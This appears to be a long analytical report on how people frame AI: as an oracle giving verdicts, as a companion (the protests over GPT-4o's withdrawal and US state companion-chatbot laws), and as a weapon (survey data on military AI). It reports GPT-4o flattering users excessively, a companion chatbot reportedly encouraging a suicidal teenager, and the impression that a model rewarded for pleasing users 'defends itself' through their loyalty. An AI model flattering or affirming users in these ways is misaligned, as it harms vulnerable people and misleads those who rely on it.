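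Companies could also change how their models answer. Cheng and colleagues added a note to each prompt saying that the user wanted to figure the matter out themselves, which made all the models they tested less likely to answer with a verdict. Asking the models to consider users' long-term goals in general did not help. When the three commercial models had to choose the user's goal from a list, they picked getting a fast answer in about half of cases. In four smaller models that anyone can download and modify, extra training on less directive answers reduced verdicts about as well as the notes did.

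Users may not like models retrained to give fewer verdicts. When 198 people compared answers from the retrained and original models, those asked only which they preferred chose the retrained model's answer 46% of the time. Those told to imagine that they wanted to reason about the situation themselves chose it 53% of the time, which is not clearly different from half. Software that scores answer quality also gave lower marks to the models that had cut back most on verdicts. A company that trains its models to please users in the moment therefore has little reason to make this change on its own initiative.

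None of these tests showed whether different answers would change what users ask for. The three-week experiment is better evidence, because people sent the balanced chatbot about a fifth fewer oracle requests than the flattering or challenging one. A rule against flattery alone might achieve little if companies replaced flattering chatbots with argumentative ones.

The case for letting people choose how AI answers personal questions is stronger than the case for banning direct advice. Nobody has shown that the requests in these conversations led to harm, and about half of the donors were content with how much they used AI. Of the 52 asked how they would like AI to answer personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own thinking, 22 leaned towards support and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. A setting could serve all three groups, although people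 who don't notice how they use AI may never change it.

This kind of reliance may also create little public demand for safeguards. Many Facebook users were angry with the company when they discovered the hidden filter, but the donors who wanted to ask for fewer verdicts mostly talked about changing themselves, for example by doubting themselves less or trusting their instincts. The researchers invited such answers by asking what donors would change in their own use, and they did not ask about companies or laws. Still, people who see their reliance on AI as their own bad habit have less reason to ask a government to address it.

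## AI as a companion: the protests over the withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the language models behind ChatGPT, many of its most devoted users said they had lost a friend. These devoted users blamed the company, whereas the people who thought they asked AI for too many verdicts mostly blamed themselves. Some observers concluded from the protests that attachment to AI makes it harder for companies to change a model for safety reasons.

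### Two withdrawals

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 without warning and stopped letting most users choose an older model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Others complained that the change had disrupted their work. Within three days of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back. He also called its sudden removal a mistake. Paying users regained access within days.

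On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse its decision. Developers could still build the model into their own products through OpenAI's programming interface (API). That access ends on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

### Whether safety was a reason

In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now had the warmth and creativity users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people used. The announcement did not cite harm to users as a reason. The decision looks partly routine, since OpenAI retired several other models on the same day and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists more that followed in March.

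But OpenAI had known for some time that GPT-4o could be too agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 the company reversed an update that had made the model flatter users absurdly. *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the company's tests before the release had looked good, partly because the few users who tried the new version liked it. In a livestream that October, Altman said GPT-4o was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want".

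OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to people briefed on the decision (*Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima). By then the company also faced 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users.

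Safety was therefore probably one reason for the final retirement, though the evidence comes from unnamed people, not OpenAI's announcement. Nobody outside the company can tell how much safety mattered compared with low use. OpenAI left the model available to developers for another 11 months, which suggests that it did not think the model was too dangerous for anyone to use. There is less evidence about the first withdrawal. OpenAI presented GPT-5 mainly as a better model, although Wu notes that later that month the company also credited it with reducing unhealthy emotional reliance.

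### What English-speaking users posted in August 2025

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. They came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them. Two people read every post and marked which of ten kinds of dependence, if any, it expressed.

About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. Some users had named their chatbot and thought its identity depended on the model, so they believed that using the same name and chat history on GPT-5 would not bring it back. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. About 13% expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, such as a creative business built around the model, and 6% expressed both.

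These shares depend on how Lai grouped the ten categories. The researchers marked 489 posts (33%) as treating GPT-4o as more than a tool, which is already more than the 27% counted as attached. Dependence on GPT-4o for work may be rarer than 13%, because Lai's instrumental categories include feeling valued or understood, which the researchers found in 143 posts. They found gains in productivity in only 55 (4%).

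Lai also argues that losing the choice of model turned private complaints into a collective claim about rights. To test this, Lai searched the posts for words about lost choice and for words about rights, such as "democracy" and "consent".

| Words about lost choice | Posts | Share that also used words about rights |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only a sudden change ("without warning") | 1,410 | 15% |
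| No option to choose ("can't choose") | 41 | 15% |
| Force ("forced", "dictated") | 31 | 52% |

Posts that described force were more than three times as likely to mention rights, but there were only 31 such posts, 16 of which mentioned rights. People who said only that they could no longer choose mentioned rights no more often than anyone else. Lai used separate word lists for force and rights, but the published examples put "removed without consent" on one and "consent" on the other, so a single phrase may have counted as both. Words about grief and friendship showed no clear link with lost choice.

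The word search also missed most of the posts that complained about lost choice. It flagged 72, whereas Lai's accuracy figures imply that human readers found an explicit complaint in roughly 340, or 23%. Complaints about choice were therefore nearly as common as expressions of attachment. But nine days of posts can't show that the way OpenAI removed the model caused anyone to move from grief to a claim of rights, and Lai treats the result as an association. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement nevertheless told journalists that the study proved the uprising was "mathematically predictable".

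Lai suggests that users protested instead of leaving because they believed their companion existed only in one company's model. They couldn't take it to a competitor, so they could only try to change the company's mind. Wu's larger collection of posts fits this explanation, since only 2% were mainly about alternatives. But not all users believed this, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people trying to recreate the model themselves.

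### The argument that attachment obstructs safety changes

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, mostly on X. Of the 74 Japanese posts, 78% expressed attachment, compared with 38% of the 76 English ones. English speakers more often joked, insulted OpenAI or criticised how it had handled the change. Naito attributes the difference to a stronger sense in Japanese culture that the self depends on relationships. The study did not test that explanation, and the Japanese and English speakers who post about ChatGPT may differ in other ways. Naito also put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, which would tend to raise the attachment figures for both languages.

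Naito concludes from these posts that a developer can easily change or remove a model before users become attached to it. Once they are attached, they experience even a safety update as having a companion taken away, and the backlash makes further changes commercially or politically difficult. Naito calls the limited period before attachment the "governance window" and recommends measuring attachment early, introducing changes gradually and letting old and new models overlap for a while.

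VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' reactions, which rewarded answers that pleased them. Pleased users grew loyal and campaigned to keep the model, so to outsiders GPT-4o seemed to be "defending itself" through them.

The events of August 2025 give this argument some support. OpenAI gave way to the protests within days and restored access to GPT-4o, so for six more months paying users could talk to a model that Altman himself said had harmed some people. OpenAI says it did this because some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's warmth, but it also mentions people who needed time to move their creative work to another model. Attachment was therefore only one cause of the delay.

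But Naito's posts are weak evidence for the wider claim. They show that many people who posted about losing GPT-4o were attached to it. Naito did not ask whether users would accept a safety update, or compare attached users with others on that question. Naito found the posts by searching for reactions to the removal, while Lai and Wu used a protest hashtag, so all three studies mostly missed users who accepted the change or never noticed it. Naito's subtitle also refers to "regulatory acceptance", but no regulator had ordered OpenAI to do anything.

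The final retirement is even harder to reconcile with the idea that the window for making changes closes permanently. Wu found that posting under #keep4o peaked around 13 February 2026, above its August level, but OpenAI still retired the model. If strong attachment were enough to block a change, the second withdrawal should have been at least as difficult as the first.

A likely explanation is that the number of attached users matters more than how strongly they feel. In August 2025, GPT-4o was the default in a product with 700 million weekly users. By February, only paying users could access it, and they had to pick it from a submenu for each new chat. OpenAI had also spent six months making its newer models friendlier. These steps probably made GPT-4o easier for OpenAI to remove, though they also meant that people kept talking to it for longer.

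The movement reasonably disputes the 0.1% figure because it counts free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. To Vima points out that even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Still, either figure describes a small minority, and OpenAI evidently thought it could upset them without much harm to its business. A company that sells only companionship might find that harder, because most of its customers would be attached to its AI.

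Wu's data also cast doubt on attachment as the main source of resistance to safety measures. In 39% of the posts that opposed changes to how GPT-4o behaved, including safety restrictions, users argued that the alternatives were worse, and in 30% they praised the model's style or the quality of its answers. Only 12% of the posts mentioned trust or a relationship with the model. These stated reasons may not be the real ones, but many of these users presented themselves as customers who had been given a worse product.

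### The users' case

Some users said GPT-4o had helped them a great deal. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said her AI persona made her feel understood and more confident. More than 20,000 people signed petitions to keep the model.

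The movement's press release cites a survey of 604 users that the movement's supporters ran. Among those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, for example because of a disability, 47% said their therapists viewed this positively and none reported a negative view. The release also compares the improvement in users' lives to the effect of antidepressants. The survey can't support that claim because its respondents volunteered and it had no comparison group, but it can show that a substantial number of people felt GPT-4o helped them.

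The same caution applies to reports of harm. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and says most involve GPT-4o. These cases are serious, but GPT-4o was the default model for more than a year, so it would appear in many of them even if it were no worse than other models. Its tendency to affirm what people say could also explain both the help and the harm, since affirmation may comfort people who are lonely but also reinforce delusions.

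Many users objected to being treated as ill. The movement says OpenAI advertised GPT-4o as a companion and then called people's attachment unhealthy when it wanted to remove the model. A member of OpenAI's technical staff known as Roon wrote on X that he hoped GPT-4o "dies soon". Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, 13% objected to this kind of contempt or to the portrayal of users as addicted or deluded. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protest as grief rather than as a rational judgment that newer models were less capable. But people who grieve for a model can still be right that a company gave them too little notice.

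The protest also shows that people can trust an AI model while distrusting the company that made it. Users who called GPT-4o their most reliable friend accused OpenAI of lying to them. In the posts Wu studied, the most common theme was OpenAI's response and whether users could still trust the company (15%), slightly ahead of experiences with GPT-4o itself. A survey that asked these users whether they "trust AI" would have missed this difference.

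### Safeguards they rejected and safeguards they wanted

The clearest conflict over a safeguard came between the two withdrawals, in September 2025, when OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to models it considered safer, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining that switching happened message by message and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had first described the system as a measure for "acute distress", whereas Turley's description covered any sensitive or emotional topic.

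Some of the anger was about secrecy. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides" and said adults should choose a model to fit their own tolerance for risk. A visible notice would address the first complaint but not the second. The movement later asked for a "safety waiver" for people who relied on GPT-4o, which amounts to opposing the safeguard itself, at least for adults who decline it. It also said the router had made the model harder or impossible to use for 79% of the accessibility users in its survey.

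Most demands were about other things. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026, and sorted them using GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o. About 27,560 posts contained at least one demand. The table lists the main demands and what each would mean for a developer that wanted to change an unsafe model. The last column is an interpretation, not Wu's finding.

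| Demand | Share of posts with a demand | Effect on a safety change |
|---|---|---|
| Explain decisions and take responsibility | 46% | Compatible with it |
| Keep or restore GPT-4o | 42% | Blocks removal |
| Stop changing how it behaves, including by routing and safety limits | 21% | Blocks many safeguards |
| Let users choose a model or refuse a switch | 20% | Blocks changes that apply to everyone |
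| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% | Delays it |
| Preserve old models or release them for independent use | 4% | Could make it impossible |

A post could make several demands, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Calls for an explanation were more than twice as common as opposition to safeguards. Wu has checked the sorting of users' reasons against a human reader on only 200 posts, and has not yet checked the sorting of demands. But even if the 21% is far off, the figures suggest that opposition to safeguards was a minority position within the protest.

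Advance notice is the easiest of these demands to grant. Platformer argued after the first withdrawal that companies should give users at least several months to leave a model, unless it risks catastrophic harm. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days in 2026, while developers using GPT-4o through the API had at least 12 weeks' warning of its final shutdown. If a model harms some people, a long notice period prolongs that harm, though a company could reduce it by closing the model to new users first.

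The demand to release the model is the hardest to reconcile with safety. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a proposal that a supporter published in October 2026. The proposal asks OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but not its training data or methods. The supporter compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. Anyone could then run GPT-4o without OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI could never recall it.

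These demands differ from the safeguards that seemed likely to follow from seeing AI as a companion, such as reminders that a chatbot is a machine. Protesters who had an AI companion mostly wanted it to stay the same, while such reminders appeal to people who worry about AI companions but don't have one.

Unlike the Facebook and Twitter users who directed their anger at the companies, the #keep4o movement also appealed to the government. Its press release called on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, and the Senate's banking committee to investigate whether OpenAI had deceived subscribers with promises about GPT-4o's future, and whether it had used safety as a pretext for giving them a different product.

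## AI as a companion: the laws on companion chatbots

Bereaved parents, who wanted the government to protect children from AI companions, have had more success than the #keep4o movement, which wanted it to investigate the loss of one. By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). New York and California passed theirs first, in 2025.

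### The first two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025. The law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by keeping up a relationship over several conversations (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025).

New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), depends more on design. It covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier conversations, asking emotional questions the user did not prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to count.

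| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that it is AI | For anyone who could reasonably mistake it for a human, and for all known minors | For everyone, at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) |
| Reminders | Every three hours, for known minors | Every three hours, for everyone |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol, with referral to crisis services | A protocol to detect warning signs and refer users to crisis services |
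| Extra protection for minors | Measures against sexual content | None |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek penalties |

New York's notice rule is in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), published by Public.Law. Mitrani reports in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that penalties can reach $15,000 a day.

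An earlier version of California's bill would have required regular outside audits and limited the use of rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use to keep people playing, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly. Two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed that version. The final law includes neither provision.

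### Later laws and proposals

The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, kept by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Tobey and colleagues compare twelve state laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most of the twelve add rules for minors, such as parental controls and measures against emotional manipulation. Connecticut bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

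California and New York have since passed stricter laws. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit. An audit requirement had been dropped from SB 243 a year earlier. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second New York law on 28 October. From 1 January 2027, companion chatbots in the state may not flatter children, encourage them to keep secrets, or claim to have emotions or a real relationship with them. The attorney general can ask a court to shut down a chatbot that breaks these rules.

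States can also act without a companion law. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

In Congress, the main proposal is the Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), which would ban AI companions for minors and make companies verify users' ages. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 in April 2026. The bill went onto the full Senate's calendar in May. The House passed its own package on children's online safety in June. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, several senators had already called that package "toothless" by the time another Senate committee advanced four measures in August, some of them on chatbots. At the end of October, the Associated Press still described Congress as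 doing little to regulate AI.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Such orders collect information and do not accuse a company of breaking the law.

The federal government could also challenge the state laws. *New York laws raise the bar in addressing AI safety*, a summary by the law firm Nelson Mullins, describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But the order also called for a national AI law that would not override state protections for children.

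### Why these laws passed

The best-known lawsuit concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024. He had confided for months in a Character.AI chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character. According to court documents described by the ABA Journal, he told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts and it encouraged him. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued, and in January 2026 Google and Character.AI said they had agreed to settle, so no court will decide in that case whether the chatbot caused his death.

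By March 2026 there were 13 such cases, most of them brought by parents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) points out that many bills, like the lawsuits, address designs that make users emotionally dependent and the lack of safeguards such as parental controls. Parents also brought their stories to lawmakers. Some watched the Judiciary Committee vote on the GUARD Act after its lead sponsor, Republican senator Josh Hawley, shared families' testimonials.

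Arguably, then, the companion framing made oversight feasible. It supplied what Entman said a frame supplies: a problem (dependence), a cause (the company's design), a moral judgment (companies should not exploit lonely children) and a remedy. People already expect anyone who befriends a child to take some care, and the framing extends that expectation to the company behind the chatbot. By contrast, a broader Senate bill was still a draft in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would impose a duty of care on AI companies in general, but no victims of future models can yet testify at a hearing.

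SB 243 met little opposition in the California legislature. All seven of its sponsors were Democrats, but it passed the Senate by 33 to 3 and the Assembly by 59 to 1, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025). Democrats held 30 of the 40 Senate seats, so at least three Republicans voted for it. The GUARD Act has 13 Democratic and seven Republican sponsors. Of the chatbot bills that the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking in March 2026, Democrats had introduced 53% and Republicans 46%.

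The changes to the GUARD Act are the most direct evidence that the framing mattered. The original bill required age checks for every user of almost any chatbot. After criticism, its sponsors limited the checks to AI companions and replaced "chatbots" with "companions" throughout its findings. EFF, a digital rights group that still opposes the bill, accepts that narrowing it removed some of the broadest problems. The companion framing may therefore have helped the bill partly because it left most of the industry unaffected.

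A rival explanation is that these laws passed because they protect children, and would have passed however chatbots were framed. Ambrose (2026) writes in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that every new technology sets off a "legislative reflex" to protect the young. In August 2026, a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act, which is mainly about social media (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). California banned addictive social media features for under-16s in the same month that it passed its audit law. Five of the twelve states did not limit their chatbot laws to companions.

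But bills to protect children do not always become law. The Senate passed a version of the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 to 3 in 2024, and the House never voted on it. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. He thought the bill might ban chatbots for minors altogether. Child protection also can't fully explain New York's first law or Rhode Island's, which have no extra rules for minors.

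Concern for children was probably the stronger force behind the laws, because the strictest rules apply only to them, while adults mostly get notices and crisis referrals. The companion framing seems to have had more influence on the laws' content. A legislature that saw chatbots mainly as oracles would have less reason to ban expressions of affection and more reason to require accurate answers. Some of the laws do include such a safeguard by forbidding chatbots to pose as licensed therapists or, in Colorado, as lawyers and dietitians.

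AI bills that aren't about companions can also pass. New York enacted the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, in the same year as its first companion law. Broad oversight has stalled in Congress much more than in the states.

### Whether a general assistant is a companion

A law that applies only to companion chatbots has to define them, and companies have a strong interest in the wording. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to get some of their key products exempted.

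ChatGPT is a borderline case. Suppose a 16-year-old boy uses it for algebra in the afternoon. After a breakup, he starts telling it about his day every night, and it remembers what he said the night before. The table gives one reading of how each definition would apply to ChatGPT in this case, but courts may disagree.

| Definition | What decides | Is ChatGPT covered? |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 | Whether it can meet social needs | Probably |
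| New York, 2025 | Whether its maker designed it to simulate a relationship | Unclear |
| GUARD Act, original | Whether its maker designed it to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship or emotional interaction | Unclear |
| GUARD Act, amended | Whether it behaves like a companion | Probably, at least at night |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | Whether it simulates human conversation | Almost certainly |

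So many users mourned GPT-4o as a friend that ChatGPT's ability to meet social needs is hard to deny. California's law exempts bots that are "used only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, but the boy also uses ChatGPT for company. *California companion chatbot bill*, an interpretation by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, likewise concludes that a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether the law covers it unless one of the exemptions applies.

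ChatGPT clearly meets two of the three conditions in New York's law, because it remembers the boy and talks with him about personal matters. It is less clear whether it meets the third, asking emotional questions without being prompted. If he writes that he can't sleep and it asks whether he misses his girlfriend, the question is arguably just a reply. Even if ChatGPT meets all three conditions, OpenAI could argue that it is exempt because it is "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency or research. That argument would be stronger if OpenAI's advertisements showed spreadsheets and homework, even though the boy's conversations would be the same. A company can therefore partly decide whether the 2025 law applies to it by marketing its product as a tool.

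New York lawmakers seem to have noticed this problem. A later bill text from the New York State Senate, apparently for the law that Hochul signed in October 2026, exempts research and efficiency tools only if they cannot respond on other topics, so ChatGPT would not qualify.

The amended GUARD Act covers any chatbot that simulates a relationship or emotional interaction and meets at least one further condition, such as that it "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". The boy's nightly conversations fit this fairly well. But the bill applies to whole chatbots rather than particular conversations, so on a strict reading OpenAI would have to stop him from using ChatGPT for algebra too. OpenAI could instead make ChatGPT refuse to discuss feelings with minors, which might protect him from dependence but would also leave him with nobody to talk to at night. EFF warns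 that fines of up to $250,000 per violation would push companies towards such restrictions.

Broad definitions can also cover products that few people would call companions. EFF gives the example of a customer service bot that recognises frustration and responds with sympathy. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that Washington's law could cover chatbots that companies use to build brand loyalty.

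Lawmakers can avoid some of these difficulties by regulating what a chatbot does instead of what it is for. Colorado covers nearly all conversational bots and requires reasonable measures against responses to minors that simulate emotional dependence, so a company gains nothing by calling its chatbot a study aid. New York's second law also bans particular behaviours, but only in companions. However, this approach creates uncertainty about which behaviours are covered. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that New York's categories leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, "Well done, that's a hard problem" encourages a child who has solved the problem but may be flattery for one who hasn't.

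### Whether reminders work

Every state companion chatbot law requires companies to tell users that they are talking to AI, and some require hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). These rules treat users' attachment to chatbots partly as a mistake about what chatbots are.

The evidence on attached users suggests that most already know their companion is a machine. The people in the *Generative Confidants* study knew this, and the #keep4o protesters knew which company had made their companion and which version of the model it ran on. They would have learned nothing new from a reminder, and someone who is lonely might find it unpleasant to hear every few hours that their friend is not a person.

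The experiments by Chen and colleagues provide indirect evidence about reliance. Their five-minute video on how language models predict words made viewers warier of self-contradictory answers but not of consistent ones. The required notices are much shorter and don't explain how a chatbot works, so they will probably affect reliance even less. But the experiments did not measure attachment, and their participants had no long relationship with the chatbot. A notice might still help a young child, or an adult who has mistaken a chatbot for a person.

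Timing also limits what reminders can do. If the boy talks to ChatGPT for 40 minutes each night, he will probably never see a three-hour reminder. Under New York's first law, he would see a notice at the start of a conversation, up to once a day. More frequent reminders would reach more users but would also be more open to legal challenge. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that recurring notices raise First Amendment questions because the government would be compelling companies to speak.

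Referring a user to a crisis line is a different kind of safeguard because it offers help without having to correct a belief. From July 2027, companies must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals their chatbots made in the previous year. That will show how often chatbots detect a crisis, but not how many people called the line. Companies don't have to report the effects of the reminders. To find out whether reminders reduce attachment, a state could have companies randomly vary the interval between reminders and compare how much time users then spend with their chatbots.

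## AI as a weapon: military uses and the race with rivals

A government can make chatbot companies protect children whatever other countries do, but when it limits its own AI weapons, it has to consider what its rivals will build. People who see AI as a weapon may therefore demand tighter control because anyone might misuse it, or faster development because a rival is building it too.

### Six military uses in nine countries

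*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a preregistered survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Finland, China and Taiwan. The polling company Ipsos ran it online between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much of the decision the AI took over.

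| Use | Lethal? | What the AI does | US average | Range of national averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | No | Analyses | 5.22 | 5.04 to 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | No | Recommends | 5.15 | 4.94 to 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | Acts | 4.99 | 4.71 to 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | Yes | Analyses | 4.85 | 4.67 to 5.41 |
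| Suggesting attack options during combat | Yes | Recommends | 4.83 | 4.45 to 5.40 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | Yes | Acts | 4.31 | 3.89 to 5.06 |

In every country, people rated the three non-lethal uses higher on average than the three lethal ones, and the fully autonomous lethal system lowest of all. In the United States, the average fell by only 0.39 points across the first five uses, then by another 0.52 for the sixth, in which the AI could kill without a human.

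The paper gives the midpoint of its 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but the midpoint is 4. Only the British average for the autonomous lethal system (3.89) is below that. An average near 4 does not mean that most people were neutral, because ratings of this system varied widely in Britain and the United States. Many people must have clearly accepted it and many others clearly rejected it.

The averages probably overstate support somewhat. They leave out people who said they could not assess any of the six uses, and these people tended to object more strongly to autonomous weapons in principle. Their share ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. The survey also described the lethal system as a "defence system" that destroys enemy units on a battlefield. Support might have been lower for an AI that chose whom to attack in a city.

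People were much stricter when asked about a principle. Agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control averaged between 5.49 in China and 6.17 in Germany. Americans averaged 6.05, yet gave 4.31 to a machine that makes such decisions. Some may make an exception for defence against enemy soldiers, and others may not have connected the two questions. People can also find a use appropriate and still want rules for it, such as a law requiring an officer to check the targets that AI identifies.

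### Why people who see more risk were more supportive

Jungherr and colleagues then tested which beliefs were associated with support for the six uses combined. For each belief, the table shows how many points higher or lower support was on the seven-point scale among people who scored one point higher on that belief but were otherwise similar.

| Belief or attitude | Difference in support |
|---|---|
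| AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Military force is sometimes necessary (hawkishness) | +0.17 |
| AI poses risks to society | +0.10 |
| International rules and institutions work | +0.10 |
| Major powers behave responsibly | −0.02 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons are wrong in principle | −0.01 |

Someone who rated AI's benefits three points higher than another person would be about 1.35 points more supportive of military AI. The questions about benefits covered topics such as economic growth and government planning, not war. People seem to judge military AI largely by what they think of AI in general, which is much more familiar to them than targeting software.

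Objections in principle made almost no difference because most of the six uses do not let a machine kill by itself. In a follow-up analysis that the researchers had not preregistered, people who objected more strongly rated the autonomous lethal system lower, by 0.17 points per standard deviation of objection. Campaigners against "killer robots" therefore have public sympathy on the weapons they name, but little of it extends to other military AI.

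People who worried more about job losses, voter manipulation, loss of control and threats to humanity were slightly more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest this may reflect a security dilemma, in which each side arms because it fears the other will. If AI is dangerous and rivals will use it anyway, an army without it may look defenceless. The researchers also suggest that people who rate AI's risks highly may simply see it as an important technology.

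Their other results give the first explanation only limited support. People who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, but the links were weak. Distrust of China had no clear link with support in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan. People with more confidence in the international order were also more supportive, although one might expect them to feel less need for new weapons. Some people may also choose high numbers for most questions, which would link their ratings of benefits, risks and confidence in the international order with their support. The survey had no question about whether people expected rivals to build military AI, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

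In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree that it requires regulation. Someone can hold this view and still want an army that can match its rivals, because the strict rules they want may be for companies.

### How a rival changes the answer

In spring 2025, the polling company Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on technological competition, asked Americans whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons that use AI. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39% supported this and 48% opposed it. When the question supposed that other nations developed such weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) adds that strong support rose from 12% to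 25% and that 3,128 adults took part. The question was about other nations in general, although the Axios headline names China.

About one American in seven moved from not supporting the weapons to supporting them, assuming nobody changed their mind in the other direction. These people would prefer that nobody had autonomous weapons, but they don't want a rival to be the only one with them. The difference between them and people who want the weapons regardless matters for arms control. The table scores four outcomes for two imaginary countries, with 4 as the best.

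| Outcome | Country that mainly fears attack | Country that wants to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds the weapon | 4 | 3 |
| Only this country builds it | 3 | 4 |
| Both sides build it | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival builds it | 1 | 1 |

The country that wants to dominate does better by building the weapon whatever its rival does, but the fearful country does better by holding back if its rival holds back too. If *p* is the probability that the rival builds the weapon, the fearful country's expected score is 4(1 − *p*) + *p* if it holds back and 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* if it builds. With these scores, holding back is better only if *p* is below one half. Two fearful countries could therefore both build a weapon that neither wanted, because each thought the other probably would. Inspections could prevent this by lowering *p*, and talk of a race could cause it by raising *p*.

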